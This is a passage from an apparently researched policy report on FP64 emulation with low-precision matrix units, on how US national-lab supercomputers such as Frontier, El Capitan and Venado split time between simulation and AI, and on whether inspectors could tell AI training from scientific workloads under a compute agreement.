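INT8 was faster than FP8 on chips that ran both well. *Accelerating Multiple-Precision LU Decomposition with Ozaki Scheme II* (2026) reports the same for precisions beyond FP64. On an H100, which multiplies FP8 matrices almost twice as fast as FP16 ones, a key step at about twice FP64's precision took 1.41 milliseconds with INT8, 1.56 with FP16 and 2.14 with FP8. FP8 is less efficient because four of its eight bits hold an exponent, which the Ozaki scheme does not use. But Nvidia has cut INT8 performance on both the B300 and Rubin, so FP8 is faster on its newest chips.

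### "FP8 is All You Need"

The boldest claim for emulation comes from Satoshi Matsuoka, director of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Kobe, home of the Fugaku supercomputer. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), he argues that FP8 matrix multiplication can do most of the FP64 work in science, not only dense matrix products.

The argument starts from FP8 products, which can be combined into FP64-quality matrix products. The basic patterns of scientific computing, such as sparse matrices, grid updates and Fourier transforms, are built from these matrix products. Solvers combine the patterns, and applications combine solvers. If each pattern can run on FP8 without losing speed, so can the solvers and applications that use them. Matsuoka's model gives a ceiling of about 135 teraFLOP/s of emulated FP64 on the B300 and 473 on Rubin. The Rubin ceiling is the chip's FP8 rate divided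 by 37. Nvidia's figure for Rubin is 200, or 42% of that ceiling.

Memory speed is central to the case for emulation. The B300's memory is fast enough for a grid update that does half an operation per byte to run at 4 teraFLOP/s, but the chip's native FP64 units limit it to about 1.3. Emulation would raise the arithmetic limit well above 4, so memory would again limit the speed. This works only if the program creates and uses the FP8 pieces inside the chip, without sending them to main memory and back.

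Matsuoka has narrowed the claim since the first version in June 2026. Three Nvidia engineers pointed out in a review that the model ignored the work of converting FP64 inputs into remainders, which the chip's ordinary integer circuits have to do. The conversion hardly matters when two dense n-by-n matrices are multiplied, because each number is used in n multiplications, but when a sparse matrix is multiplied by a single vector, each matrix entry is used in only one. Matsuoka conceded that, with the conversion software available then, these sparse products run better on the native FP64 units. A program that uses the same matrix repeatedly could convert it once and store the remainders, but they take up so much memory that the program would reach only about 35% of the speed that memory would otherwise allow.

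Three-dimensional Fourier transforms are the other exception. For a grid of 1,024 points in each direction, Matsuoka estimates that the B300 would take 63 to 87 milliseconds with emulation, against 12.9 if memory were the only limit. That would still be faster than using the chip's native units. In the September revision, Matsuoka accordingly calls FP8 a "candidate" for the main work in "matrix-dominated" calculations, supported by integer arithmetic, some FP32 and a native FP64 fallback. This claim is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. It also rests largely on projections from a model, and Matsuoka has left the systematic measurements to a later paper.

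### The dispute over emulation

Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied matrices with condition numbers from 1 to 10¹⁷ and found that, with enough pieces, emulated results stayed close to native ones throughout. At the upper end both may be far from the true answer, but emulation did not increase the error. The tests suggest that bad conditioning, which critics have often raised, is not the main problem with emulation.

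Emulation failed when numbers of very different sizes shared a row. FP64 gives every number its own exponent, but the Ozaki scheme uses one scale for a whole row. If it kept seven digits, a row containing 5,000,000 and 0.1234 would become 5,000,000 and 0. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two between 2⁻ᵐ and 2ᵐ and divided the matching rows of the other by the same factors, which should leave the product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer every time, but the emulated result lost some accuracy even at modest m and was plainly wrong from about m = 34.

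Nvidia's safeguards address this objection for the slicing version, since they measure the spread of the numbers' sizes and add slices or switch to native FP64. Switching requires native FP64 units, however, and on a B300 a program that switched would run more than 50 times slower than with emulation. The tests also don't establish how often real data would trigger the switch. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* describes a project to find out when emulation is safe and when its hidden drawbacks become too great.

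Memory is a harder problem. For matrices of 40,960 rows and columns, the inputs and output occupy 37.5 gigabytes. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that the INT8 pieces took another 64 to 83 gigabytes, about tripling the total, and the B200 ran out of memory. The online note *Ozaki scheme* points out that many scientific programs are already short of the fast memory on accelerators. The amount of extra memory depends partly on how the software is written. For 16,384-row matrices, Uchino and colleagues put it at 27 gigabytes with 14 INT8 divisors, while Świrydowicz and colleagues, using a later version of the same software, needed 13 gigabytes with 16 divisors. Programs can also compute the result one block at a time, as Uchino and colleagues suggest, without losing much speed if each sum still has many terms.

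The broadest objection to emulation is that most scientific work isn't matrix multiplication. Of the 11 applications and benchmarks that Świrydowicz and colleagues studied, only HPL consisted mostly of large dense matrix products, and they estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. That figure looks low because their sample includes a benchmark that only measures memory speed but none of the quantum chemistry or electronic-structure codes that rely heavily on dense matrices. But the sample also includes fluid flow, particle transport and heat conduction, which are much closer to what weather centres and weapons laboratories run.

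In reply, Matsuoka proposes recasting such work as matrix multiplication, and Nvidia has taken a step in that direction with an alternative to Fourier transforms for simulating incompressible fluids. Rewriting a large code this way could take years. The weapons laboratories had to make a similar effort when they moved to GPUs.

Emulation also departs from IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge that their software treats negative zero as plain zero and does not produce an infinity or a NaN in every case where FP64 would. This can matter because some programs check for these values to detect failed calculations. But emulation gives more consistent results than native FP64, because whole-number sums come out the same in any order. Świrydowicz and colleagues got bit-for-bit identical results from all three chips with emulation, while native FP64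 results differed from chip to chip, and differed more as the matrices became worse conditioned.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells chips that need emulation and AMD will sell one that does not. Dan Ernst, who runs Nvidia's supercomputing products, maintains that emulation is at least as accurate as FP64 matrix hardware, while AMD's Nicholas Malaya doubts that good benchmark results will carry over to physical simulations (Dataconomy, citing The Register). Even so, Nvidia kept 33 teraFLOP/s of native FP64 in Rubin, and AMD is testing emulation on the MI355X. According to TechBriefly (2026), Malaya has said that the method would be ready if a customer could run two versions of a program and get the same answer sooner from the emulated one. It is probably ready for large dense matrices with well-behaved data, but nobody has yet shown that it can replace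 FP64 hardware for a weapons or climate code that combines many kinds of calculation.

### What a chip's formats still reveal

Having few FP64 units no longer rules a chip out for scientific use. The B300 would score about 0.4 on APP, the US export measure for scientific computing, compared with 20 for the H200. Yet the GB300 test produced FP64-quality matrix products at 74 teraFLOP/s, more than the H200's peak of 67. Chips with strong FP64 can also be aimed at AI. AMD describes the MI430X as a chip for both science and "sovereign AI", meaning national AI projects.

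Benchmark scores may become less informative too. Nvidia's version of HPL uses native FP64 by default but can use emulation instead, according to *Nvidia and fp64?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Emulation could raise an AI machine's HPL score and lower its ratio of HPL-MxP to HPL, making it look more like a scientific machine.

Heavy use of a chip's FP8 units could come from either AI training or an emulated simulation. A meter that counted low-precision operations would record about 37 for each FP64 operation emulated. If 10,000 Rubin chips ran emulated matrix products in FP8 at Nvidia's rated speed, the meter would reach 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the same total as in the language model example, in about 22 hours.

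Heavy use of native FP64 units is still good evidence of simulation, because AI training gains almost nothing from the extra digits. A government could disguise AI training as simulation by running it in FP64, but on an H200 the matrix multiplication would take about 15 times as long as in FP16. On a machine as large as El Capitan, that slowdown might be acceptable.

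## What runs on the shared machines, 2018 to 2026

A chip that can run both climate models and AI training may in practice be used for only one. The best public evidence of what these machines run comes from Frontier at Oak Ridge, where scientists publish their methods and speeds. The weapons laboratories reveal much less about El Capitan and Venado, a smaller machine at Los Alamos, and their announcements often mix finished work with plans.

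### Two simulations on Frontier

Frontier has 9,408 nodes, according to *A Scalable Real-Time Data Assimilation Framework for Predicting Turbulent Atmosphere Dynamics* (2024). Each node has four MI250X accelerators, and each accelerator has two GPU dies (separate pieces of silicon) with 64 gigabytes of memory apiece. Many papers count each die as a GPU, which gives Frontier 75,264 GPUs. The GPU counts below follow the same convention.

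The Simple Cloud-Resolving E3SM Atmosphere Model (SCREAM) is a climate model with grid cells small enough to simulate large storm clouds directly. Coarser models estimate their effects with formulas. In 2023, SCREAM's developers ran it on nearly all of Frontier with cells 3.25 kilometres wide, and it simulated 1.26 years of weather per day of computing. Like most climate codes, it normally uses FP64.

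Finer cells slow SCREAM sharply. At 1.25 kilometres, each cell is 2.6 times narrower in both horizontal directions and the time steps must be about 2.6 times shorter, so the work grows 17.6-fold. The speed falls from 460 simulated days per day to about 26, the figure *Integrating a Python Dynamical core into ICON* (2026) gives at this width. Simulating a century would take almost four years. ICON, another climate model, has reached about 146 simulated days per day at the same width, though in a different configuration. Even at that speed, a century takes more than eight months, so climate scientists have good reason to want the largest machines.

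Quantum-materials codes such as DFT-FE calculate how electrons are arranged in a solid or molecule, which determines properties such as a metal's strength. Solving the exact equations for thousands of interacting electrons is far beyond any computer, so density functional theory, the method behind DFT-FE, replaces most of the interactions with a formula based on the density of electrons at each point. *DFT-FE* (2019) reported that the code could handle about 60,000 electrons. *Roadmap on Electronic Structure Codes in the Exascale Era* (2022) describes its later use on Summit and other machines to study large DNA molecules and defects in alloys.

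In 2023, a team led by the University of Michigan used 8,000 of Frontier's nodes to model 619,124 electrons in a metal alloy. The program ran at 660 petaFLOP/s, or 43% of those nodes' peak FP64 speed. It reached that share of the peak because much of the work was dense matrix multiplication. It did most of its arithmetic in FP64 and some steps in FP32.

The calculation also used some AI. Density functional theory relies on an approximate formula, and the team replaced the usual version with a small neural network it had trained on more exact calculations of much smaller systems.

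### A trillion parameters for ten iterations

Oak Ridge has also tested how fast Frontier can train language models. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) measured training speed for models with 22 billion, 175 billion and one trillion parameters.

A trillion parameters need at least 14 terabytes of memory during training. Each takes six bytes for its value (one copy in FP32 and one in FP16), four for the latest estimate of how it should change, and four for a running average of earlier estimates. One die has 64 gigabytes, so the team had to spread a single copy of the model over hundreds of dies.

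The team divided the model in two ways. It split every matrix across the eight dies in a node, and each die multiplied its own part. These dies had to exchange results after every layer, so the team kept them in the same node, where the links are faster. The team also divided the model's 128 layers into 64 stages on different nodes. Text passed through the stages in order, in many small batches so that few stages were idle. One copy of the model thus took 8 × 64 = 512 dies. The largest test ran six copies, each working on different text, on 3,072 dies.

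Each die sustained 61.2 teraFLOP/s in FP16, or 32% of its peak, for a total of 188 petaFLOP/s on 4% of Frontier. The speed per die stayed the same as the team went from 1,024 dies to 3,072.

This was a speed test, and the team did not try to train any of the models to completion. They first ran the trillion-parameter model for only ten iterations. Dash and colleagues calculate that training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or 20 years at 188 petaFLOP/s. At the same speed per die, all of Frontier would take about ten months. It would take 15 days to complete the training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations used as an example throughout.

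The ten-month figure is probably optimistic. Each copy of the model processed 1,600 samples of text before every update to the parameters. Frontier has room for 147 copies, which would process about 235,000 samples per update. The largest batch Dash and colleagues knew of in the training of an openly released model was about 8,000 samples, and they warn that training can become unstable with very large batches. Giving each copy fewer samples would avoid this, but the chips would then sit idle for more of the time.

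AMD's chips were less of an obstacle. The standard training software was written for Nvidia GPUs, but the team converted the CUDA code with an automatic tool and worked with AMD to adapt several libraries. Unusual hardware at a scientific centre is therefore weak evidence that nobody can train a language model there.

### A climate model trained like a language model

ORBIT is a weather and climate model that learns from data instead of solving physical equations. Wang, Liu and colleagues built versions with 115 million to 113 billion parameters (*ORBIT*, 2024). All are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The images are maps of up to 91 variables, including temperature, wind and humidity.

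ORBIT's training data came mostly from simulations. Wang and colleagues first trained the model on 1.2 million snapshots, at six-hour intervals, from ten conventional climate models. They then adjusted it with data for 1979 to 2018 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and tested its forecasts on 2020.

On 49,152 dies, about 65% of Frontier, the 113-billion-parameter version ran at 684 petaFLOP/s and a 10-billion-parameter version ran at 1.6 exaFLOP/s. Both used BF16 for most of their multiplications. The largest model took 0.8 hours to go through the data once. Wang and colleagues trained for two and a half passes, which would take two hours at this speed and require about 5 × 10²¹ operations. ORBIT has more parameters than the example language model, but training it takes about 1/1,200 as much computation because it uses much less data.

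The forecasting results come from a much smaller model than the speed records do. Wang and colleagues found that the 115-million-parameter version scored up to 52% better than ECMWF's physical model at 14 days and about the same at one day. Its maps had cells about 156 kilometres wide at the equator, so unlike SCREAM, it could not show individual storm clouds.

| Program | Share of Frontier | Main formats | Speed |
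|---|---|---|---|
| SCREAM, 3.25 km cells | nearly all | usually FP64 | 1.26 simulated years per day |
| DFT-FE | 85% | FP64, some FP32 | 660 petaFLOP/s |
| Language model, 1 trillion parameters | 4% | FP16 and FP32 | 188 petaFLOP/s |
| ORBIT, 113 billion parameters | 65% | BF16 and FP32 | 684 petaFLOP/s |
| ORBIT, 10 billion parameters | 65% | BF16 and FP32 | 1,600 petaFLOP/s |

The materials calculation and the largest ORBIT model ran at almost the same rate, so a meter that counted operations but ignored their number format would give nearly the same reading for both.

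Later climate AI has also used Frontier-scale computing. *ORBIT-2* (2025) describes a model that adds fine detail to coarse climate maps, and reports training it with up to 10 billion parameters on 32,768 GPUs. *Global Attention with Linear Complexity for Exascale Generative Data Assimilation* (2026) reports that STORM, which uses generative AI to combine forecasts with new observations, ran on the full Frontier system that year.

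### How to make a surrogate model

ORBIT was trained mainly on the output of other models, so it resembles a surrogate model, though most surrogates are much smaller. Surrogates matter for a compute agreement because they make AI training an ordinary part of a simulation project.

Suppose engineers want to know how often a part will fail, given small manufacturing variations in five of its dimensions. If about one part in 1,000 fails, they need roughly 100,000 simulated parts to see 100 failures and estimate the rate to within about 10%. If each simulation takes 100 node-hours, the study would occupy all of El Capitan for about 37 days. A surrogate could reduce the work as follows:

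1. The engineers choose a range for each of the five dimensions and pick 2,000 combinations spread evenly over those ranges.
2. They run the full simulation once for each combination and save the five inputs with the result. This takes about 18 hours on all of El Capitan.
3. They set aside 200 of the results and train a neural network on the other 1,800 to predict each result from its five inputs.
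4. They test the network on the 200 results it has not seen.
5. If the errors are small enough, they use the network to estimate the results for 100,000 new combinations, which takes seconds.
6. They rerun the full simulation for some of the predicted failures. Where the network was wrong, they add the new results to the training data and train it again.

Training a network with a million parameters on 1,800 examples, going through them 1,000 times, takes about 10¹³ operations, which one accelerator at full speed can do in less than a second. Almost all the computing in such a project goes into the simulations. ORBIT's 5 × 10²¹ operations are about 500 million times as many as the small network's. Knowing that a project trains AI on simulation results is therefore little help in estimating how much AI computing it needs.

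*Statistical treatment of convolutional neural network super-resolution of inland surface wind* (2022) describes a surrogate trained on the output of a 40-day SCREAM climate simulation. The surrogate is a neural network that adds fine detail to coarse maps of wind speed.

A surrogate also inherits the errors of the simulation it was trained on, and it can fail badly outside the range of its training data. ERA5 partly corrected ORBIT with data from real weather. Weapons designers can compare a surrogate with old test records and laboratory experiments, but they cannot explode a new device to check it.

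Engineers can reduce this dependence on the surrogate by combining it with a few full simulations. If ten full simulations average 52, and the surrogate averages 50 on the same ten inputs but 47 on 10,000 others, a corrected estimate of the average is 52 + (47 − 50) = 49. The full simulations correct the surrogate's bias, and its runs cover many more cases. Sandia has added more advanced methods of this type to Dakota, its software for measuring uncertainty. NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025) reports that these methods can make such studies up to 100 times as efficient.

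### AI's share of the machines' time

Public data on the share of these machines' time spent on AI are poor. Adding up the record runs described in papers would not give that share, partly because the runs are so short. ORBIT's two hours on 65% of Frontier amount to about 0.015% of the machine's annual capacity. The experiments and failed attempts before a successful run surely took much longer, but papers seldom record them.

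Counting projects can also understate AI's share of computing time. If 99 teams ran simulations on Frontier in a given year and one team trained a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, AI would account for 1% of the projects but, at the speed Dash and colleagues measured, more than 80% of the computing time.

Many projects are also hard to classify. The materials calculation used a neural network inside a physical simulation. *A Scalable Real-Time Data Assimilation Framework for Predicting Turbulent Atmosphere Dynamics* describes a single workflow on Frontier that keeps training a neural network while a statistical filter compares its forecasts with new observations. Labeling such a project either "AI" or "science" would count all its computing hours in one category, even though it involves both.

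AI and simulation have also run side by side on the same machine for years. *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems* (2019) reports AI training on Summit during normal operations, while other users' programs ran on the remaining nodes. Measurements of the whole machine, such as its total power use, would have included both.

AI has thus been an established use of the US Energy Department's open supercomputers since Summit, and AI programs have occupied most of Frontier for short periods. The department's plans suggest that this use will grow. DOE (2026) lists surrogate models and automated laboratories among the ways it is using AI to change research. But none of this establishes AI's normal share of the hours. To measure that, the computing centres would have to sort the node-hours in their job records by type of program and decide how to count programs that are only partly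 AI.

### El Capitan and its open sibling

El Capitan did some unclassified work before it moved to classified networks. A team led by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) used it to predict protein structures with AI, the laboratory reports. Another group simulated rocket exhaust with more than 100 trillion cells, according to LLNL's *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan*.

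The rocket group stored some of its numbers in shorter formats to fit that many cells into memory. El Capitan has about 45,000 chips with 128 gigabytes each, which allows at most 58 bytes per cell. A simple fluid simulation keeps five numbers for each cell (density, energy and momentum in three directions). These take 40 bytes in FP64, and a program that keeps both old and new values needs 80. Short formats are therefore useful in simulation even when they do not speed up the arithmetic.

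The classified work began at the end of March 2025. By August, Livermore's designers had used El Capitan for the annual assessment of the stockpile, and NNSA reports that they completed sets of three-dimensional runs at medium resolution and several single runs at high resolution. A set of runs with slightly different inputs shows how much the uncertainty in those inputs affects the result. The designers ran sets only at medium resolution, which suggests that large sets at the highest resolution still took too much time or computing power. NNSA does not give the number of runs, their size or their speed.

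LLNL (2026), the laboratory's annual report for 2025, links El Capitan's simulations to three weapons programmes, including the W87-1, a warhead to be built entirely from newly manufactured parts. It credits modern computing and experiments with letting the laboratories certify "new components and all-new weapons". This supports a 1990s complaint about the test ban, that simulation would help the nuclear powers develop new weapons as well as maintain old ones.

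The use of AI in this classified work is less clear. Livermore has worked on machine learning for weapons design since at least 2019, when it combined several efforts into a project called Vidya, according to LLNL. Before El Capitan began classified work, LLNL (2025) said the machine would run simulations together with large machine-learning tools. Such simulations can serve as training data for surrogates, but the announcements of finished work do not include the number of surrogates that designers have trained this way or their uses.

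LLNL (2024) also promised AI assistants trained on classified data. The laboratory's annual report says that nearly all employees use LivChat, a generative AI tool, but does not say that it was trained on classified data, so the promise remains unconfirmed.

Sandia says one of its AI agents follows instructions in plain English, such as removing all holes below a certain size from a digital model of a part, and does in under a second a job that used to take hours or days. For the W93, a planned warhead, Sandia cut the time to build and test a model of the whole system from six months to six weeks. NNSA attributes this to AI tools together with better ways of dividing the model into cells, and the simulations also ran 35 times as fast on a new GPU machine, so AI's contribution can't be separated from these figures.

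Livermore also has Tuolumne, an unclassified machine with the same MI300A chips as El Capitan and about a tenth of its capacity. It lets the laboratory work with outside researchers on problems similar to its own. The University of Utah's *The Tuolumne Supercomputer at LLNL* (2025) features the machine in announcing SAGEST, a $16 million university project to simulate how materials behave at hypersonic speeds. NNSA is paying for the project, one of nine such university centres it selected in 2025.

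Tuolumne and El Capitan share a design, so inspectors could use Tuolumne to learn what a normal simulation looks like on an MI300A without seeing any weapons data. El Capitan may run a different mix of programs, however.

Weapons simulation also runs on smaller systems. In June 2026, Livermore put a cluster called Lynx into production for this and other security work, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawrence Livermore deploys Lynx supercomputer for stockpile stewardship* (2026). Livermore is also the main data centre for a classified network that lets weapons sites share designs and simulations (the Enterprise Secure Network Hub; LLNL, 2026). An agreement that covered only the most famous machine would therefore miss part of the work.

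### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos has the clearest public case of a commercial AI model running on a weapons laboratory's supercomputer. NNSA (2025) announced in August that the laboratory's Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year, and researchers at all three weapons laboratories share it.

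The machine has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper modules, each combining a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation, and 920 modules with only CPUs. During its first year, when it was open to unclassified research, scientists used it to study materials, disease and the electricity grid. NNSA said the machine's classified uses would include research on the ageing of plutonium and on protection against biological threats.

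NNSA describes Venado as running OpenAI's finished models, which usually takes far less computing than training them, but the hardware could also train models. If each GPU sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, as in the earlier example with 10,000 chips, Venado could perform the 6 × 10²⁴ operations in the language model example in about 68 days. An agreement that limited only training would permit the announced use, but inspectors would have to confirm on a classified network that Venado was running models and not training them.

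The announcement shows that the models were running but gives no results from their classified use. Its main scientific examples come from Venado's first year, before the OpenAI models arrived. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, predicted that work that once took years could take months, but he was talking about AI's potential, not Venado's results.

### The Genesis Mission and Aires Tide

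On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and combine them with AI and the government's scientific data. The mission's first supercomputer is Lux at Oak Ridge, which went live in November 2026 and has planned uses from nuclear fusion to weather prediction, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026). Livermore reports that it leads ten early Genesis projects and contributes to 19 others, in fields that include fusion, materials, biology and Earth science.

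The programme also covers nuclear weapons. Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA, wrote that it would improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production (Williams 2026, *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*). He also wants the laboratories to be able to produce new weapons quickly, beyond those already planned. The main evidence he offers that these goals can be met is Aires Tide, a test vehicle that the laboratories built in five months.

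Aires Tide is a cone-shaped test vehicle, not a warhead. It is 11 feet (3.4 metres) tall and measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the team used AI to design the vehicle's internal structure, decide where to put sensors and power connections, and improve its resistance to heat and stress. Sandia then had the body 3D-printed in a nickel alloy as seven nested pieces in less than six days. Livermore contributed simulations and used AI to optimise the payload.

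According to Williams, the design program was a leading commercial AI model running on classified computers with no outside connection, under safeguards configured for national security work. NNSA (2026) reports that the team used both Venado and El Capitan. No figures are public for how much computing the design took. Aires Tide is therefore evidence that the laboratories use AI and simulation in the same project, but not that they need a large AI machine to do so.

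The laboratories built the vehicle and drop-tested it twice in Utah in May 2026, from 32,000 feet (about 9,800 metres). NNSA called the tests successful. According to Sandia's account of the 19 May test, the vehicle was a half-size version that researchers released from a balloon.

The claims about speed and cost are harder to assess. NNSA says the laboratories developed Aires Tide seven times as fast as with traditional manufacturing and at one-fifteenth of the cost. Sandia says the work took five months instead of the usual two years or so, which is about five times as fast. The two figures may cover different stages of the work. Neither account separates the savings due to AI from those due to 3D printing, and the laboratories did not build a comparison vehicle without AI.

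Aires Tide was also an easier project than a weapon. Sandia calls it a concept demonstrator that was never meant for production. Researchers could drop it, recover it and examine it, which designers of a nuclear explosive cannot do. The project supports Williams's argument for faster flight tests much better than it supports his larger promise of faster warhead design.

Williams distinguishes between using AI to design weapons and using it to decide when to fire them, a decision he says belongs to the president alone. Under a compute agreement, weapons design would come up on the laboratories' own machines, where one project can now pass a design between a commercial AI model and a physical simulation.

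### Mission and Vision

The next machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, are intended for both kinds of work from the start. HPE will build them with Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which pairs a new CPU with the Rubin GPU. NNSA (2026) expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028 and says the platform will support scientific computing and "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The laboratory planned to receive its first server with the new CPU for testing in the summer of 2026.

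Williams says the machines will cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes". NNSA does not explain which tasks this refers to or how it arrived at the figure. Replacing a single simulation with a surrogate might give that much speedup, but the runs needed to train and check the surrogate would still take time, as would any experiments.

Using Rubin will test the claims about emulated FP64, since its native FP64 rate is only about half what an MI300A reaches without using its matrix units. Galen Shipman, who designs large systems at Los Alamos, said fast memory and support for complex applications were priorities in the laboratory's work with Nvidia.

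## Telling a simulation from AI training, 2010 to 2026

Mission and Vision will use the same Rubin chips for simulation and AI, so inspectors will not be able to tell from the hardware alone which one they are running. Inspectors could try workload classification, inferring the kind of program from measurements such as power or network traffic. This usually gives the right answer in published tests, but most of those tests involved known programs and operators with no reason to hide anything. Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare its programs and then rerun some of the work. That is more reliable but requires access to the code, which weapons laboratories are unlikely to give.

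### What an observer can measure

A large training run and a typical simulation differ in several measurable ways. The last column gives the effect of the changes in number formats, including emulation.

| Measurement | Large training run | Typical simulation | Effect of changing formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over time | Regular cycle, about once a second | Varies, may follow the time steps | Small for the cycle, but total energy says less about operations |
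| Matrix units | Busy, in 16 bits or fewer | Mostly idle | Large: emulation uses the same units |
| Memory traffic | Many operations per byte | Few operations per byte | Moderate |
| Traffic between chips | Sums across all copies of the model | Mostly exchanges between neighbouring blocks | Small |
| Size and length | Up to tens of thousands of chips for months | Usually smaller and shorter | Small |

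Memory traffic can still help distinguish many simulation codes from training. If emulation replaced each FP64 operation in the metal-bar calculation with 37 FP8 operations, the calculation would go from about 0.3 operations per byte to about 11. Large matrix multiplications in training do hundreds or thousands of operations per byte, so the two would still look different. A materials code that consists mostly of dense matrix products would be much harder to tell from training.

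A chip's power draw shows when it is busy more reliably than how much arithmetic it does, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values and where the data are stored. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the resulting uncertainty on Nvidia's A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's maximum in its declared format. The figure can exceed one because the chip can do more operations in the same time if the hidden work uses a shorter format.

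Traffic between chips depends on how a program divides its work, so number formats affect its volume more than its pattern. The pattern is a weaker clue when a simulation uses Fourier transforms or solvers that link all the cells, because these, like training, need communication across the whole machine.

### Fingerprinting supercomputer jobs

Computing centres wanted to know what their users were running long before anyone proposed a compute agreement. The monitoring of exported Crays had relied partly on program names in the logs. Peisert (2010), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, pointed out that users can change those names. *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, Peisert's report, proposed identifying a program from the messages its parallel parts exchange. A centre could then compare a job with the user's usual work or with the purpose for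 which it had granted computing time. The method identified some codes "with a high degree of accuracy". Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012) extended the idea to sorting programs into several classes in *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*.

*Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) instead identified programs by their power draw, which an observer can measure without access to the software. These studies are encouraging because they used real supercomputer programs, but they assumed that operators were not hiding anything. Recognising a familiar program is also easier than working out what an unfamiliar one does.

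The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made a large public dataset for this kind of research. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster with Nvidia V100 GPUs. For each GPU, a classifier received about one minute of data on seven quantities, including power, temperature and memory use, and chose among 26 types of neural network. The best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It was right 93% of the time when the minute came from the middle of a job and at most 83% when it came from the start. Tang and colleagues suggest that different programs look alike at first because they are all loading data.

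All the labelled jobs were neural networks, so these figures measure how well a classifier can tell one AI model from another, not how well it can tell AI from a simulation.

### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing, already know about their customers' work. Their billing records list the number and type of chips and the hours of use. They also monitor power and network traffic to keep their clusters running, and some record how busy each chip's arithmetic units and memory are. Providers normally do not look at a customer's code or data.

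Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication between chips and little outside traffic. They thought providers could probably distinguish such runs from scientific work. However, a high-resolution climate run can also occupy most of a machine for months with little outside traffic. Those features are better at separating training from inference, in which a finished model must exchange data with users.

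Heim and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt published accuracy figures, which had reached about 95%. Researchers had mostly run the test programs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' work would vary more. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a provider had to report every suspected violation to a regulator.

Billing records can rule out many jobs without classifying the workload. One hundred H200s running at their FP16 peak for a week can do at most 6 × 10²² operations, 1% of the total for the language model example used throughout. Since long runs often consist of many shorter jobs, inspectors would have to add up the jobs in each project.

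### The experiments of 2026

Four experiments from 2026 tested detection on newer hardware or in realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors built into Nvidia GPUs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to check whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied what a meter for a whole data centre could show.

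| Experiment | Data | Main result | Work other than AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, nine readings per second | 98.2% accuracy on whether a chip was training | 185 runs, 65 of them scientific |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings, 10 million readings per second | 97% accuracy on training, inference or other work | 25 small programs, including an idle chip |
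| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power traces for a data centre | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | A few artificial loads |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings, one small language model | At least 99.9% of five-second training windows flagged | Flagged as undeclared |

Rahman and Tajdari provide the most direct test of science against AI, but their accuracy figure mostly reflects other work. Only 65 of the 537 runs without training were scientific, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of many bodies attracting one another. In 30-second windows, the classifier mistook 3.06% of work without training for training. If the runs were about equally long and all these mistakes fell on the scientific ones, it would have misjudged about a quarter of the scientific windows. The true rate may be far lower, but the overall figure can't settle it. (Rahman and Tajdari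 also cite the MIT dataset as earlier evidence that classifiers can separate AI from other computing, which its labelled jobs cannot provide.)

An hour contains 120 of these 30-second windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, an hour-long simulation would set off nearly four false alarms. Combining the windows would remove random errors, but a program that resembles AI training throughout would still cause a false alarm.

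When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on a GPU model left out of its training data, it was still more than 99% accurate on undisguised programs. That is promising for inspectors who will encounter new chips, but all nine models were made by Nvidia, and Frontier and El Capitan use AMD chips. The method also assumes that the operator cannot falsify the sensor readings. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the tamper-resistant equipment needed to ensure this does not yet exist.

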